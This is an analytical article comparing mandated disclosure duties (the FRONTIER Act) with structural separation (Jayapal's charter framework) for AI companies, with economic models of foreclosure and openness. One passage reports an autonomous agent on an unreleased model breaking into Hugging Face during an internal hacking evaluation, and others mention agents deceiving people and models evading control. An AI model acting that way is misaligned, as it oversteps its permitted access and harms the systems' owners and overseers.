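# Mandated technical disclosure as an alternative to breaking up AI companies

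## The two remedies and the harms they are meant to reduce

Mandated technical disclosure is a legal duty to give technical information to the public, a regulator, an auditor or a rival. Governments impose such duties on drug makers, banks and telephone companies, and several now impose them on companies that build artificial intelligence. Disclosure has been proposed for controlling the largest AI companies as an alternative to structural separation, a rule or order that forbids one company to own two kinds of business. For AI, separation usually means that a company renting out computing power could not also build the models that run on it. Disclosure is what lawyers call a conduct remedy, an order that leaves a company whole but requires or prohibits certain conduct.

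In late 2026 the US Congress has a proposal of each type before it, and neither is law. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), published on 1 October, outlines a National AI Charter Act under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would leave companies intact and require them to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

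### The charter framework

Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, wants every AI company to hold a federal charter before it does business in the United States. Her proposal follows the model of national bank charters and borrows pre-release testing from the rules for nuclear materials. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, gives the fullest account of the terms. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, and every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.

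The ban on owning both infrastructure and systems comes with supporting rules. Chartered companies could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. The framework also prohibits interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals, so a cloud company could not sell its model division and then buy back influence through a large minority holding. Companies that use market dominance to suppress competitors could face further separation orders. When asked at a Washington event on 1 December, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

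All of this is still an outline, and no bill has been introduced. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the outline does not define "AI company" or explain how the ownership rules would apply to particular corporate structures. Some model developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, have built large data centres for their own use. If owning such a site counts as owning infrastructure, the rule would reach well beyond Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

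The charter would also require extensive disclosure. Executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and certified nonprofits could test them afterwards. Jayapal's framework combines separation with inspection, which makes it stronger than separation alone but an imperfect test of what a split would achieve by itself.

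### The FRONTIER Act

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though laws set the threshold differently. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and then groups developers by financial criteria.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
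| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain an independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

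The duties accumulate, so a very large developer would have to meet all of them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction is odd because the bill tells the Under Secretary to weigh advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing and so would be a reason to lower the thresholds.

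The bill covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

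Under the bill, an outside auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its own framework, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass. For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government that judges whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The bill defines adequate measures as those that reduce risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted method exists for quantifying either the benefits or the risk. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would approve or reject them.

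The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no chance to soften the draft. The developer then has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier has seven more to give a signed opinion on whether they suffice. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and for renewable periods of 90 days under a final one. Breaking such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill therefore also combines disclosure with a power to suspend, so it would not show how much disclosure could achieve alone.

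Six members, three from each party, sponsored the bill, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft already provided for licensed verifiers under the director of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

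November's midterm elections changed the bill's prospects. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the subjects of recent state transparency laws. On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, and the new version adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Rep. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected caucus chair,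 is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers while a Republican holds the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring judges in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that this split makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

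### The layers of the industry and who owns them

The AI industry has four layers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their systems on that hardware. Application companies build chatbots, coding tools and office software on top of the models.

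Some firms work in several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. Amazon rents out computing power, sells access to AI models through its Bedrock service, and develops its own Nova models.

Investment ties the remaining firms together. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, a stake the two firms valued at roughly $135 billion. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court filings showed that Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights, in early 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Funding rounds change these percentages quickly, but suppliers have kept investing in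 their customers, which spend much of the money with those suppliers.

Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, examined such deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). The agency had ordered the companies to provide information under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone in it. Staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, revenue-sharing rights, and varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and that the contracts required developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. They warned that the deals could limit other firms' access to computing and engineers, make it harder for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud partner sensitive technical and business information that its competitors cannot get. They did not find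 that any company had broken the law. The report is good evidence that cloud companies can favour their partners, but weak evidence that they have done so.

The FTC staff's findings also show what compelled disclosure can do before anyone chooses a remedy, since much of the information had been in confidential contracts. The FRONTIER Act would require a little more disclosure. A large developer would have to give the government the name of everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it if it is privately held, or at least 50 percent if it is publicly traded. The filing would not cover cloud contracts, where FTC staff found most of what worried them.

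### Two groups of harm

Competitive harm in this industry takes three main forms. Foreclosure means using control of something rivals need, such as computing power, to weaken or exclude them. A cloud company short of chips might serve its own model team first and make a competing developer wait, or charge it a higher price. Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer takes another, such as an AI assistant that comes only with an office suite. Lock-in means that switching providers is difficult or expensive. A developer that has written its training software for one cloud's special chips, or committed to years of spending with one provider, may stay even when another offers better terms.

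The first safety harm comes from dangers that a developer knows about or could have found but outsiders cannot see, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon. Developers may also keep incidents to themselves, so neither the government nor other laboratories learn from them. Racing is harder to attribute to one company because each developer cuts testing short for fear that a rival will release first.

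A breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 helps to distinguish the remedies. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agent was taking part in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and it ran on an unreleased model. Two days after the disclosure, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It might not cover a repeat of the breach, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing and its duties apply only to systems that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident, with no exception for tests, but does not define the phrase. Separating OpenAI from its cloud-company shareholders would not have stopped it from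 running the same evaluation.

Conversely, a cloud company could quietly give its own model division the newest chips six months before anyone else. This would put no lives at risk and cause no incident, and a developer could fully comply with the FRONTIER Act while it happened.

### What each kind of disclosure could reach

"Transparency" covers at least three different duties, and they differ most in who receives the information.

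Model documentation is a written account of how an AI model was trained, what it can do, how it was tested and what risks were found. It goes to the public or a regulator and is meant to reduce hidden dangers. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026), presenting a bill called the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, complained that information about training data and testing is generally unavailable to the public, although people encounter these models in lending, housing and health care. The FRONTIER Act's report on each new model is also documentation, but it is narrower because it centres on catastrophic risk. Documentation does little about market foreclosure, because a rival that reads how a model was trained still needs chips to train its own.

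Audit access is the right of an outside examiner to query a model, inspect its internals or read company records. The information goes only to the examiner, who must keep it confidential, so it can include material too sensitive to publish. Audit access is mainly useful for uncovering dangers and incidents that a company would prefer to leave out of its documentation. An auditor with the right records could in principle also detect foreclosure, by comparing how long a cloud company's own engineers and its outside customers wait for the same chips. Neither the auditors nor the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be responsible for detecting foreclosure.

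An interoperability specification is the technical description another company needs to make its product work with a given system. The recipient is a competitor, and the specification is mostly meant to reduce lock-in. A developer with full documentation of two clouds' chips and interfaces can move between them, or threaten to. Specifications also help against tying, since a rival assistant can plug into the office suite. They don't help a developer if the cloud company refuses to rent it capacity. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require such specifications, which is the largest gap in any claim that it could replace separation.

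Racing between developers falls outside all three. Some disclosure might slow a race by showing that a rival is less far ahead than people feared, or speed it up by confirming their fears. Proposals to exempt safety agreements between developers from antitrust law aim at racing more directly.

All of these duties are more useful when the disclosure is verifiable, meaning that someone outside the company can check it against evidence the company cannot easily fake. How verifiable the disclosures are under the FRONTIER Act varies by duty. A model report relies on the developer's own statements, with penalties for knowingly false ones and an exception for reasonable ones made in good faith. The annual auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may insist on review at its own premises. The verifier of a very large developer has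 a stronger position because security rules must be narrowly tailored and its report must describe any material limit on what it could see. The text leaves open whether "systems" includes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour.

### Degrees of separation

Separation also varies in strength. Divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of a company, applies to one firm at one time and doesn't stop it from later building or buying its way back into the business it gave up. A line-of-business ban prevents this by forbidding a whole class of companies to enter a type of business. Jayapal's supporters often cite the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept commercial banks out of most investment banking. Her infrastructure-or-systems rule is a ban of this kind, and a company already in both businesses would have to divest one to comply.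 In 2021 she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a similar rule for dominant online platforms. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but it never became law.

A milder measure, which falls short of strict structural separation, keeps one owner but puts the businesses into separate divisions, each with its own managers and accounts, and limits what information may pass between them. In 2005 the British telephone company BT agreed with its regulator to place its local network in a division called Openreach, which opened the following January and had to serve rival phone companies on the same terms as BT's own retail business. For AI, a similar arrangement might answer the FTC staff's worry that cloud companies learn their customers' secrets. The motive to exploit those secrets would remain, because the same shareholders would still gain when their model took customers from a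 rival's. Someone would also have to check that the divisions followed the limits on sharing information, which would again require disclosure.

### The case for separation

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the fullest legal argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They find concentration within and across the layers of the industry, and trace it to the technology. Chip factories, data centres and training runs cost so much to start and so little to extend that a few firms come to dominate. They argue that ordinary antitrust suits, which punish particular conduct after the fact, work badly in such markets. American law has long governed railways, electricity and telecommunications with standing rules, and they would use the same tools for AI, including structural separation, duties to serve all customers on equal terms,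 and public provision of computing.

The argument for separating cloud businesses from AI models is that a company selling computing to model developers while competing against them profits from treating them worse. An equal-terms rule forbids this but does not remove the incentive, so a regulator must detect small differences in price, priority and technical support. A cloud company that owns no models has an interest in selling to everybody. The argument is good as far as foreclosure goes, but it assumes that the cloud company will not favour one developer by contract instead, which is presumably why Jayapal's framework also bans exclusive deals and cross-holdings.

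The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation critical of the large technology companies, reached a similar position but was more suspicious of disclosure. Its *Computational Power and AI* (2023) discussed separating cloud infrastructure from model development, among other breaks in the supply chain. *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) argued that audits tend to reduce a social problem to a technical flaw, put the burden of finding it on people with few resources, and risk entrenching the industry's power because the companies help decide what counts as passing. AI Now was writing chiefly about bias and discrimination. Its objections are somewhat weaker for catastrophic risk, since a licensed verifier has legal access to company records that a volunteer auditing a hiring tool from the outside lacks. The concern about entrenching the industry's power still applies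 in full, because under the FRONTIER Act the developer picks its verifier from the licensed list and presumably pays for the work.

Jayapal extends the argument to safety. In her 2026 Capitol Forum essay, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate*, she argues that AI risks share a cause in "underlying market structures, surveillance business models, and profit motives", so treating them one at a time leaves the cause in place. She cites a student who died after taking a chatbot's advice on drugs, and agents that deceive people and hack systems. These examples show that harms exist, but not that integration with a cloud or a search engine produced them. A free-standing chatbot company would have the same reasons to keep its users talking.

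### The case for disclosure

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act start from how little anyone knows about testing AI for dangerous capabilities. The methods change every few months, so a law that prescribed one would soon be outdated. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, favours the bill because it keeps technical standards out of statute and lets licensed verifiers judge whether each very large developer's framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for licensed verifiers and so has a stake in the idea, adds that verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unsound. The bill does allow this, but it also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves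 wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Losing the licence is therefore nearly the only penalty a careless verifier would face.

The sponsors stress that the disclosure duties are proportionate. According to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, tying the duties to large research budgets spares smaller firms needless red tape. A separation rule could not be targeted as narrowly, because it would burden both the integrated companies and the developers that depend on their investment. Under a ban on cross-equity stakes, for example, Anthropic would lose Amazon and Google as shareholders. The sponsors also promoted the bill as a way to make rules uniform. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes the aim as one national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules, but Trahan's rewrite gives up most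 of that uniformity.

These arguments are about safety, and Obernolte and Trahan do not present their bill as a remedy for market power. People who want to use disclosure against foreclosure and lock-in look instead to the courts, above all the Google search case. In September 2025, a federal judge in that case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals.

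## Economic models of when disclosure can replace separation

The case for separation rests on the claim that a cloud company with its own model profits from mistreating rival developers. This is not obvious, because rivals pay for the computing they use, and the cloud company loses that revenue if it drives them away. Since the 1980s, economists have worked out when a supplier gains from mistreating its rivals despite the lost sales, mostly for telephone networks and computer software, and several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI.

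### When bad service pays

Suppose one company owns both a cloud and a model, and a rival developer runs its own model on that cloud. The rival has 100 customers, and each brings the cloud owner $2 of hosting income. A customer who switched to the owner's model would bring in $10, made up of $2 for hosting and $8 for the model. The owner therefore earns $200 from the rival's customers. It then gives the rival's requests a lower priority, so answers arrive late. Thirty customers switch to the owner's model, ten leave altogether, and sixty put up with the delay. The owner now earns $300 from the thirty who switched and $120 from the sixty who stayed, so its income rises from $200 to $420.

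In this invented example, the owner loses $2 on each customer who leaves and gains $8 on each who switches, so bad service is profitable whenever more than one customer switches for every four who leave. This is true however bad the service is. A delay that makes three customers switch and one leave earns the owner only $22, but it is much harder to prove than a more severe degradation.

Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, proved a general version. In the model, one company has a monopoly on an input, such as access to local telephone lines. It sells the input to everybody at the same price *w* and also owns one of the firms that turn it into a finished service. It can raise the other firms' costs through delays or poor connections, but it earns nothing directly from doing so.

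The proof depends on how the monopolist's total profit changes when rivals sell one more unit and its own subsidiary's sales stay the same. The monopolist gains its margin on the input, *w* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of producing it, but the extra unit also lowers the retail price *p* on everything the subsidiary sells. Because the subsidiary has already chosen its most profitable output, the two effects add up to *w* + *s* − *p*, where *s* is a firm's other cost per unit. This sum is a rival's cost per unit minus its price, which must be negative because a rival that lost money on each unit would stop selling. The monopolist therefore gains whenever a rival sells less, and it keeps gaining as it raises rivals' costs until they leave the market.

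Economides also found that the monopolist would not want to degrade the input for everyone, including its own subsidiary. An inspector should therefore check whether rivals get worse service than the subsidiary, since poor service to everyone has other causes. The proof assumes that rivals cannot buy the input elsewhere and that customers regard all the finished services as interchangeable. Neither assumption holds for cloud computing, where a developer can choose among at least three large suppliers, so the result describes an extreme case.

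### What each remedy changes

Separation takes away the $8. If a cloud company that owns no model degrades the rival's service, thirty customers switch to another model but stay on its cloud, and it collects $2 from ninety customers instead of a hundred. Its income falls from $200 to $180, so it has no reason to degrade the service, and nobody has to monitor it.

Disclosure doesn't change the $220 gain, but it raises the chance of detection. A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $220. If auditors would catch the owner one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $2,200, which is eleven times what the owner earned from these customers by treating them fairly. If they would catch the owner eight times in ten, a penalty above $275 is enough. If a legislature won't set the penalty above the owner's whole $420, the detection rate has to exceed 52 percent.

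Some disclosure also reduces the owner's gain from degrading a rival's service. Suppose published specifications let the rival move customers to another cloud within days, so that the same bad service sends ten customers to the owner's model and forty-five elsewhere. The owner's income falls to $190, and degrading service is no longer profitable. Public figures on service quality could have a similar effect, because a developer that can see unequal treatment can leave without waiting for a regulator. Both effects depend on another cloud having spare chips.

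### How stakes and exclusive contracts bring the motive back

A separation order may leave part of the $8 with the cloud company, for example if it sells its model division but keeps a share of the profits. Each customer who switches then brings it $2 plus that share of $8, and the thirty together bring $60 plus the same share of $240. Degrading the rival becomes profitable again once the share passes 20/240, a little over 8 percent. At 27 percent, roughly Microsoft's 2025 stake in OpenAI, the cloud company would earn roughly $245 by degrading the rival. A revenue-sharing agreement has the same effect without any shares changing hands.

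A stake in the rival reduces the cloud company's incentive to mistreat it. If the cloud company held equal shares in both developers, and both earned $8 per customer, it would lose its share of $320 in the rival's earnings and gain its share of only $240 from the other developer. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so a ban on all such stakes could remove a restraint on mistreatment along with a motive for it.

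An exclusive contract can give a cloud company a reason to favour an AI developer it doesn't own. Suppose the favoured developer has promised to run only on this company's cloud, while a rival developer buys half its computing elsewhere. Each of the rival's customers is then worth $1 to the cloud company, and each one who switches to the favoured developer is worth $2.

| Cloud company's position | Income if it serves the rival fairly | Income if it degrades the rival's service |
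|---|---|---|
| Owns the favoured model | $200 | $420 |
| Owns no model but hosts the switchers | $200 | $180 |
| Holds 27 percent of the favoured developer | $200 | $245 |
| Holds 27 percent of each developer | $416 | $374 |
| Holds no stake; the favoured developer is exclusive and the rival splits its computing | $100 | $120 |

The exclusive contract is no longer profitable if the rival responds by moving everything to the other cloud. The partial stake in the favoured developer still yields a gain of about $45, but a penalty of about $450 would deter even if auditors caught only one case in ten. Weak audits are therefore more likely to be adequate after partial separation, and better audits reduce the danger from any remaining stake.

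### Foreclosure in AI inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell it to companies that build applications, and also compete with those companies through their own products. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to makers of coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this conflict, which is one layer above the conflict between clouds and models. A rule that only forbade owning both a cloud and a model would leave the conflict between developers and application companies in place.

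In the model, one provider chooses the quality of service it gives its own application and the quality it gives its rivals'. The difference between the two comes out as

gap = (1/γ) × { α·m·S·[(1 − S) + s] − p·ρ·η / q }

The first term in the curly brackets is the gain from winning customers. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that depends on inference, and with m, the provider's profit margin on its own application. S is that application's market share and s is each rival's. The second term is the access revenue the provider loses when bad service keeps rivals out of the market. It grows with p, the price rivals pay for access, and with η, how strongly their entry responds to quality. The remaining symbols are ρ, the probability that a rival enters, q, the quality rivals receive, and γ, how steeply costs rise with quality. Discrimination is profitable when the first term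 is larger. This condition generalizes the comparison between the $8 and the $2.

Besanson then estimated service gaps for four companies using data from April 2026. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the reported gaps are 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, which is small compared with its sales to other companies. The figures are not measurements, since no systematic public data on service gaps existed. Besanson chose several inputs by judgement, partly to keep the gaps between 0 and 0.3.

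The listed inputs do not reproduce the figures either. With Google's values and twenty rivals, the formula cannot give more than about 0.05 at any market share. Solving the model's conditions for quality gives rivals about 0.19 and Google's own products at most 0.08, which would mean Google does not discriminate. The ranking of companies also depends on how many products each one owns, which is not a term in the formula. The directions of the effects are sensible and worth keeping. Their sizes, and the estimate Besanson based on them of $35 billion to $95 billion a year in lost welfare, are not evidence that any company degrades service.

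Besanson recommends conduct rules and calls structural separation a last resort, because separation would end the motive to foreclose but also destroy economies of scope, the savings from doing two things in one firm. The paper compares the regimes in only a few words each, and its model never simulates a separated industry. The baseline also sets the term for economies of scope to zero. The preference for conduct rules may be right, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

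One extension deals with a company that withholds its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with stronger hacking abilities, to only about twelve partners. Restricting access can protect the public or handicap competitors, and the two look alike from outside. Besanson would require the company to publish its reasons, open its choice of partners to audit, and state the technical conditions for releasing the model. Besanson judged that Anthropic had met these requirements, since it had stated a purpose, included its competitors Google and Microsoft, and committed to a wider release once safeguards were ready. Separation could not settle a case like this, because a company with no other business might still withhold a model for good or bad reasons.

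### The Neutral Inference proposal

The conduct rules come from an earlier policy essay with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026). They would apply only to a provider that many products depend on, that outperforms close substitutes, and that competes with its own customers. The provider would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. When its assistant chooses among tools or services for the user, the provider would have to record which were eligible, which the assistant picked, and whether a commercial deal affected the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers similar terms.

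Auditors would send comparable requests through both channels and flag lasting gaps, such as delays on the slowest requests that differ by more than 15 percent over seven days. They would not need the model's weights or private user data. Besanson and Celani also propose regular audits, interim orders when auditors find discrimination, and penalties tied to inference revenue.

In the worked example, this raises the chance of detection without changing the gain. The threshold matters because giving rivals worse service is profitable at any scale. A provider that kept its rivals 14 percent slower would pass the test every week, and it would also profit every week if a few customers moved to its own product. Besanson and Celani cite research suggesting that a dominant firm may prefer rivals that are "living but not thriving", and a tolerated gap of 14 percent could produce roughly that.

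Detection is also harder than a matched test suggests. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some guessed that the company had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists capacity shortages, shifting workloads and drifting benchmarks as other explanations and concludes that only a dedicated audit over time could tell them apart. An auditor who can show a gap but not its cause will struggle to justify a penalty of $2,200, or even $275.

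### When forced openness raises prices

Both proposals assume that a company required to disclose will not change its behaviour in other ways. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) drops that assumption. In the paper's economic model, a developer licenses its foundation model to a deployer, which adapts it into a product. A competing developer arrives in the second period. The first developer sets a high or a low fee and decides how open to be. Openness covers documentation, tools, licence terms and access to the foundation model's weights.

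Openness lowers the deployer's costs now, but it also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt later. The deployer's experience with the first model discourages switching, because in the basic version that experience is useless with any other model. The deployer stays with the first model if *k* × *Q* is at least as large as the first period's openness, where *Q* is how much it invested in adapting the model in that period and *k* is how strongly experience cuts later costs.

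When *k* is low, the developer doesn't try to keep the deployer, so it charges the high fee and opens fully. At middling values, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer. When *k* is high, it charges the low fee, which encourages heavy use, and relies on the resulting experience to keep the deployer. A law requiring full openness removes the developer's reason to charge the low fee in the first period, because the deployer will leave in the second whatever the developer does.

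In the paper's illustrative example, with *k* at 0.26, the law raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Investment in adapting the model falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second, when the competitor's model has become easier to use. Total welfare drops by about 3 percent in what Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

The trap occurs only in a narrow range. At these values the model covers *k* from 0 to about 0.267, and the law lowers welfare only above about 0.257. At intermediate *k* the law raises welfare because it ends the restriction on openness without changing the fee. In a nearby set of values, adding a computing cost equal to 5 percent of the deployer's revenue per unit turned the welfare loss at *k* = 0.26 into a gain. The trap can also disappear if experience with one AI model helps with another. The economic model lets the developer charge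 only two prices, and its law forces disclosure of everything useful for adaptation, which goes far beyond the FRONTIER Act.

Still, a legislator can use the mechanism to judge which recipients of disclosure to worry about. It depends entirely on what competitors can reuse, so it applies to interoperability specifications and published weights but hardly at all to disclosure to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction, but they do not claim that confidential disclosure would leave society better off, since that depends on leaks, compliance costs and safety benefits outside their model.

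### User feedback and the return of concentration

Separation may also fail to last. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models four developers in a market where user feedback improves a developer's model and a better model attracts more users. The outcome depends on the ratio between how fast a company turns usage into training data and how fast that data goes stale. In the simulations, a developer that starts with 10 percent more data loses its lead when the ratio is below about 1.5 and ends up with the whole market when it is above that.

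They conclude that breaking up a dominant developer would be futile above the threshold, because the pieces would consolidate again, and that the law should instead require leaders to share feedback data. The breakup claim is a comment on their simulations, which did not include a breakup. The market stays competitive at their baseline ratio of 1.2.

The paper's algebra gives the threshold little support. The formula for instability divides the rate at which new data arrives by the rate at which old data decays. In a steady state those rates are equal, so the ratio that is supposed to decide the outcome drops out, and the remaining baseline values imply a market that always tips. The paper's own tests also weaken the case for data sharing. Switching feedback off completely, which goes further than any sharing law could, slowed concentration but did not stop it when customers quickly abandoned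 lagging models.

In any case, the argument is about splitting one developer into several. Separating clouds from models creates no new developers, and a leader with a feedback advantage would keep it after losing its cloud. The argument still supports a more modest point, that a separation rule addresses the motive to degrade service but not other sources of concentration, so supporters of separation would still need a remedy for feedback if it matters as much as Zhang and Zhang suppose.

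### What separation costs

A single firm may design chips, data centres and AI models together more cheaply than separate firms could, but none of these economic models estimates that saving for AI. The more developed argument concerns double margins, where two separate companies each add a markup and the customer pays both.

In a simple case from Cowan (2026), *Input Price Discrimination and Vertical Integration*, requiring a monopolist to treat retailers equally hurts consumers, and separation hurts them more. The monopolist has no production costs, supplies two retailers and owns one of them. Customers buy 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If the monopolist may favour its own retailer, it supplies that retailer at cost, shuts out the other and charges customers $50. If a regulator requires equal wholesale prices, the monopolist charges both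 retailers $40 and customers pay $60. If the monopolist owns neither retailer, customers pay about $67.

That result assumes that the supplier charges a simple price per unit. Cowan notes that a separate supplier could get back to $50 with a fixed fee plus a lower unit price, and large cloud contracts, with their minimum spending commitments, already look more like this. The result also assumes identical products, so customers lose nothing when the independent retailer disappears, whereas AI customers would lose a distinct model and any future improvements to it. Cowan's conclusion reverses when the monopolist faces one upstream competitor. The integrated firm can refuse to supply the independent retailer, the competitor then raises its price, and welfare falls. This strategy does not work against three or more suppliers, roughly the number of large clouds, assuming each has spare capacity.

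Cowan's argument is about prices. It is weaker against a rule on service quality, because a discount to the company's own division can reach customers, whereas deliberately delaying rivals' service is pure waste. But a provider could easily get around a rule limited to quality by charging its rivals more instead of slowing them down. That is presumably why Besanson and Celani also ask for non-discriminatory terms, but Cowan's objection applies to those terms.

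Xu and colleagues found that the welfare effect of merging a model developer with a deployer depends on how much the deployer learns from using one model. They compared separate companies with a merged company tied to its own model. At their illustrative values, the merger cuts welfare by more than half when the deployer gains nothing from experience, because it can no longer switch to a model that is easier to adapt. The merger raises welfare once *k*, the strength of the learning effect, passes about 0.18. The study covers model developers and application companies, so its numbers are of little use for judging cloud providers, but they do show that a blanket rule for or against separation would be wrong for some markets.

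### Weaker incentives to invest

Cloud companies invest heavily partly because they expect to profit from models as well as from computing. Separation would remove the profit from models, and an equal-treatment rule would reduce it. Besanson shows that if investment depends on such profits, the best rule tolerates a limited gap in service between the provider's products and everyone else's. This result follows almost directly from the assumption. Besanson suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15, but calls that range a policy judgement and does not derive it from the model.

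The effect can also extend to the customers a rule is meant to protect. Inderst and Valletti (2006), in *Price Discrimination in Input Markets*, found that more efficient buyers get lower prices when a supplier may discriminate, so a uniform price can weaken a buyer's incentive to cut its own costs. In AI, the comparable buyer would be a developer that makes its model cheaper to run and hopes to negotiate a better rate. A rule that lets prices vary with volume and cost, as Besanson's does for volume, would preserve much of that incentive.

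Disclosure discourages investment less than separation does, because the provider keeps both businesses and gives up only the profit from mistreating rivals. An integrated firm may have counted on that profit too when it planned its data centres, but a regulator has little reason to protect that profit.

### Disclosure that helps rivals collude

Companies that want to keep prices high without a formal agreement have to notice when one of them offers customers a better deal. Published data on price, speed and capacity would help them do that. Suppose a cloud company quietly offers better service at the same price and earns an extra $60 a month until its competitors notice, after which a price war costs it $200. If they take six months to notice, the company gains $160 overall, so customers get the better service. If monthly disclosures reveal the change after one month, it loses $140 overall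 and would have done better not to try.

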